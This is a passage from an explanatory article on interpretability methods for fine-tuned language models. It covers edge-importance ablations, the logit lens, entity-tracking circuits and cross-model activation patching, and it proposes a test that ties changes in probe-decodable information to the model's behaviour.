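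Li and colleagues therefore tested the 400 highest-ranked edges by replacing their contributions. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% when they replaced 400 random edges. In a separate test, they kept only the top 400 edges and set all other contributions to zero, which preserved at least 90% of performance. These results are hard to reconcile, because if the other edges contribute so little, corrupting about 1% of GPT-2's edges at random shouldn't reduce performance this much. Misleading signals may do more harm than missing ones, but the drop from replacing random edges is still surprisingly large.

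The layers whose attention changed most were generally not the ones with the highest importance. The attention changes were spread more evenly across layers than importance was. Measured by CKA, hidden states changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network. Li and colleagues call the relation between change and importance weak, but they support this with layer-by-layer graphs rather than a correlation coefficient.

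The attention measure is limited too, because it cannot detect changes in the feed-forward steps, which make up a large share of the important components. Some of the mismatch could come from measuring change only in attention but importance in all components.

### What the output head and the importance scores measure

In one measurement that they describe as probing, Li and colleagues use the model's own output head instead of a trained classifier. The head normally turns the final hidden state into word predictions, but they apply it to the hidden states of every layer, a technique known as the logit lens. After fine-tuning, the accuracy of these predictions rose mainly in the later layers.

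Such a rise in accuracy means that the output head can more easily produce the right answer from those hidden states. A trained probe might have found the same information there before fine-tuning, in a form that the head could not use. Low accuracy in an early layer is also ambiguous. The information may be missing, or it may be present in a form that the head cannot use, because the head is trained on the final layer's hidden states. The results are therefore closer to those of a transferred probe than a retrained one.

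The importance scores show which components the fine-tuned model relies on, not which ones made it better than the base model. Suppose the edges at layer 5 have a total importance of 10 both before and after fine-tuning, while those at layer 20 go from 1 to 4. Layer 5 is still more important in the fine-tuned model, but only layer 20's importance increased.

If fine-tuning mostly reuses existing components, we would expect many important layers to change very little. The mismatch that Li and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the changed layers producing the whole improvement, but it shows that the size of a change cannot replace a test of importance.

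One experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to testing the changes themselves. Fine-tuning on one task usually harmed performance on a different kind of task, and the harm tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more of their important components. When they froze the shared components during fine-tuning, performance on the other task was between 2% and 84% better than with ordinary fine-tuning in all nine cases. This suggests that changes to the shared components caused some of the harm. However, freezing almost any part of a model might reduce forgetting, and they don't report results for freezing an equal number of other components.

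### The same attention heads before and after fine-tuning

The most direct way to test whether a change improved the answers is to copy internal states from the adapted model into the base model. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues did this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) for entity tracking, the ability to remember facts about things mentioned earlier in a text. They gave models descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in box F", followed by an incomplete sentence such as "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

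One study compared the base model Llama-7B with three adapted versions: Vicuna, trained on user conversations; Goat, trained on arithmetic with LoRA; and FLoat, trained on the same arithmetic data with full fine-tuning. The two arithmetic models were much better than Llama-7B at tracking what each box contains, although their training didn't include that task.

Prakash and colleagues first identified which attention heads Llama-7B uses for the task. They replaced the signals between pairs of heads with signals from a different set of boxes and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Discarding the heads that made little difference left a circuit of 72 heads in four groups. One group collects information at an earlier mention of the box's label, and another receives it where the question names the box. A third carries it to the last token, where the final group uses it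 to find the object and retrieve its name. The circuit passes along the position of the right object in the text rather than the name of the box or the object.

They then tested the same 72 heads in every model, replacing the output of all other heads with its average.

| Model | Full model | The 72 heads | Share of full accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (base) | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 97% |
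| Goat | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0% or 1%, so the heads that the base model uses are also central to the adapted models. In the arithmetic models, these heads alone outperform the whole base model.

The last column can make these heads' share of the improvement look larger than it is. Goat improved on the base model by 16 points, and its version of the 72-head circuit accounts for 7 of them, or 44%. For FLoat, the figure is 6 points, or 38%. Even these gains may not come from the heads, because the test left all the feed-forward steps in place, and arithmetic training had changed those too.

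When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat separately, they found 175 heads in each, including most of the original 72. They conclude that fine-tuning enhances the existing mechanism without fundamentally altering it. That seems right for the general method of tracking positions, which was the same in all the models. But both arithmetic models also used about a hundred more heads, which were needed for full accuracy.

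### Copying states from the adapted model

To learn why the adapted model performs better when the same heads are found in both models, Prakash and colleagues ran the base and adapted models on the same text. They then replaced the output of selected heads in the base model with the adapted model's output, a method they call cross-model activation patching. This improved the base model's accuracy, and they traced most of the improvement to better information about the position of the correct object.

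A simple formula gives the share of the improvement that such a copy transfers:

$$R = \frac{F(\text{base with copied states}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{adapted}) - F(\text{base})},$$

where $F$ is accuracy on the task. If the base model scores 66%, the adapted model 82%, and the base model with copied states 78%, then $R = 12/16$, or 75%. (The 78% is invented.) Copying states in the opposite direction tests whether the adapted model needs the change. The shares for different components don't have to add up to 100%, since two components may carry the same improvement.

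If copying succeeds, the copied states carry part of the improvement, but the weights responsible may be in lower layers, as in Laubrock's experiments. Copying can also fail simply because the base model's upper layers can't use the adapted model's states.

The apparent effect of an intervention also depends on which output tokens are measured. Entity tracking has a one-word answer, so measuring the next token is enough. In longer answers, some features affect later tokens more than the next one. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) identifies such features in Gemma 2 by altering a hidden state and measuring how the predictions change at each later position. Someone who measured only the next token could wrongly conclude that these features had no effect.

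### Testing a property and a change together

In the earlier example, an invented model learned to judge grammaticality, and grammatical number became six points more decodable at layer 11. Different results at that layer would support different conclusions.

| Result at layer 11 | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| A retrained probe predicts number more accurately after fine-tuning | Number became more decodable there |
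| Removing number harms the adapted model more than removing random directions | The adapted model uses directions that help predict number |
| Edges into the layer have high importance in the adapted model | The adapted model relies on the layer, whether or not fine-tuning changed it |
| Restoring the base model's hidden states makes the adapted model's judgments worse | Changes at or below layer 11 contribute to its accuracy |

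None of these results alone would establish that the change in number information improved the judgments. A more specific test would combine removal with copying. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that number probes use in either model. The researcher could then replace each of the adapted model's hidden states with

$$h' = h_{\text{adapted}} + P\,(h_{\text{base}} - h_{\text{adapted}}),$$

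which restores the base model's values along those directions and leaves everything else as fine-tuning made it. If accuracy fell further than it did after restoring an equal number of random directions, the change along the number directions would be contributing to the adapted model's judgments. Kumar and colleagues' objection would still apply, so the probes should be trained on sentences in which number is unrelated to grammaticality and to other obvious cues.
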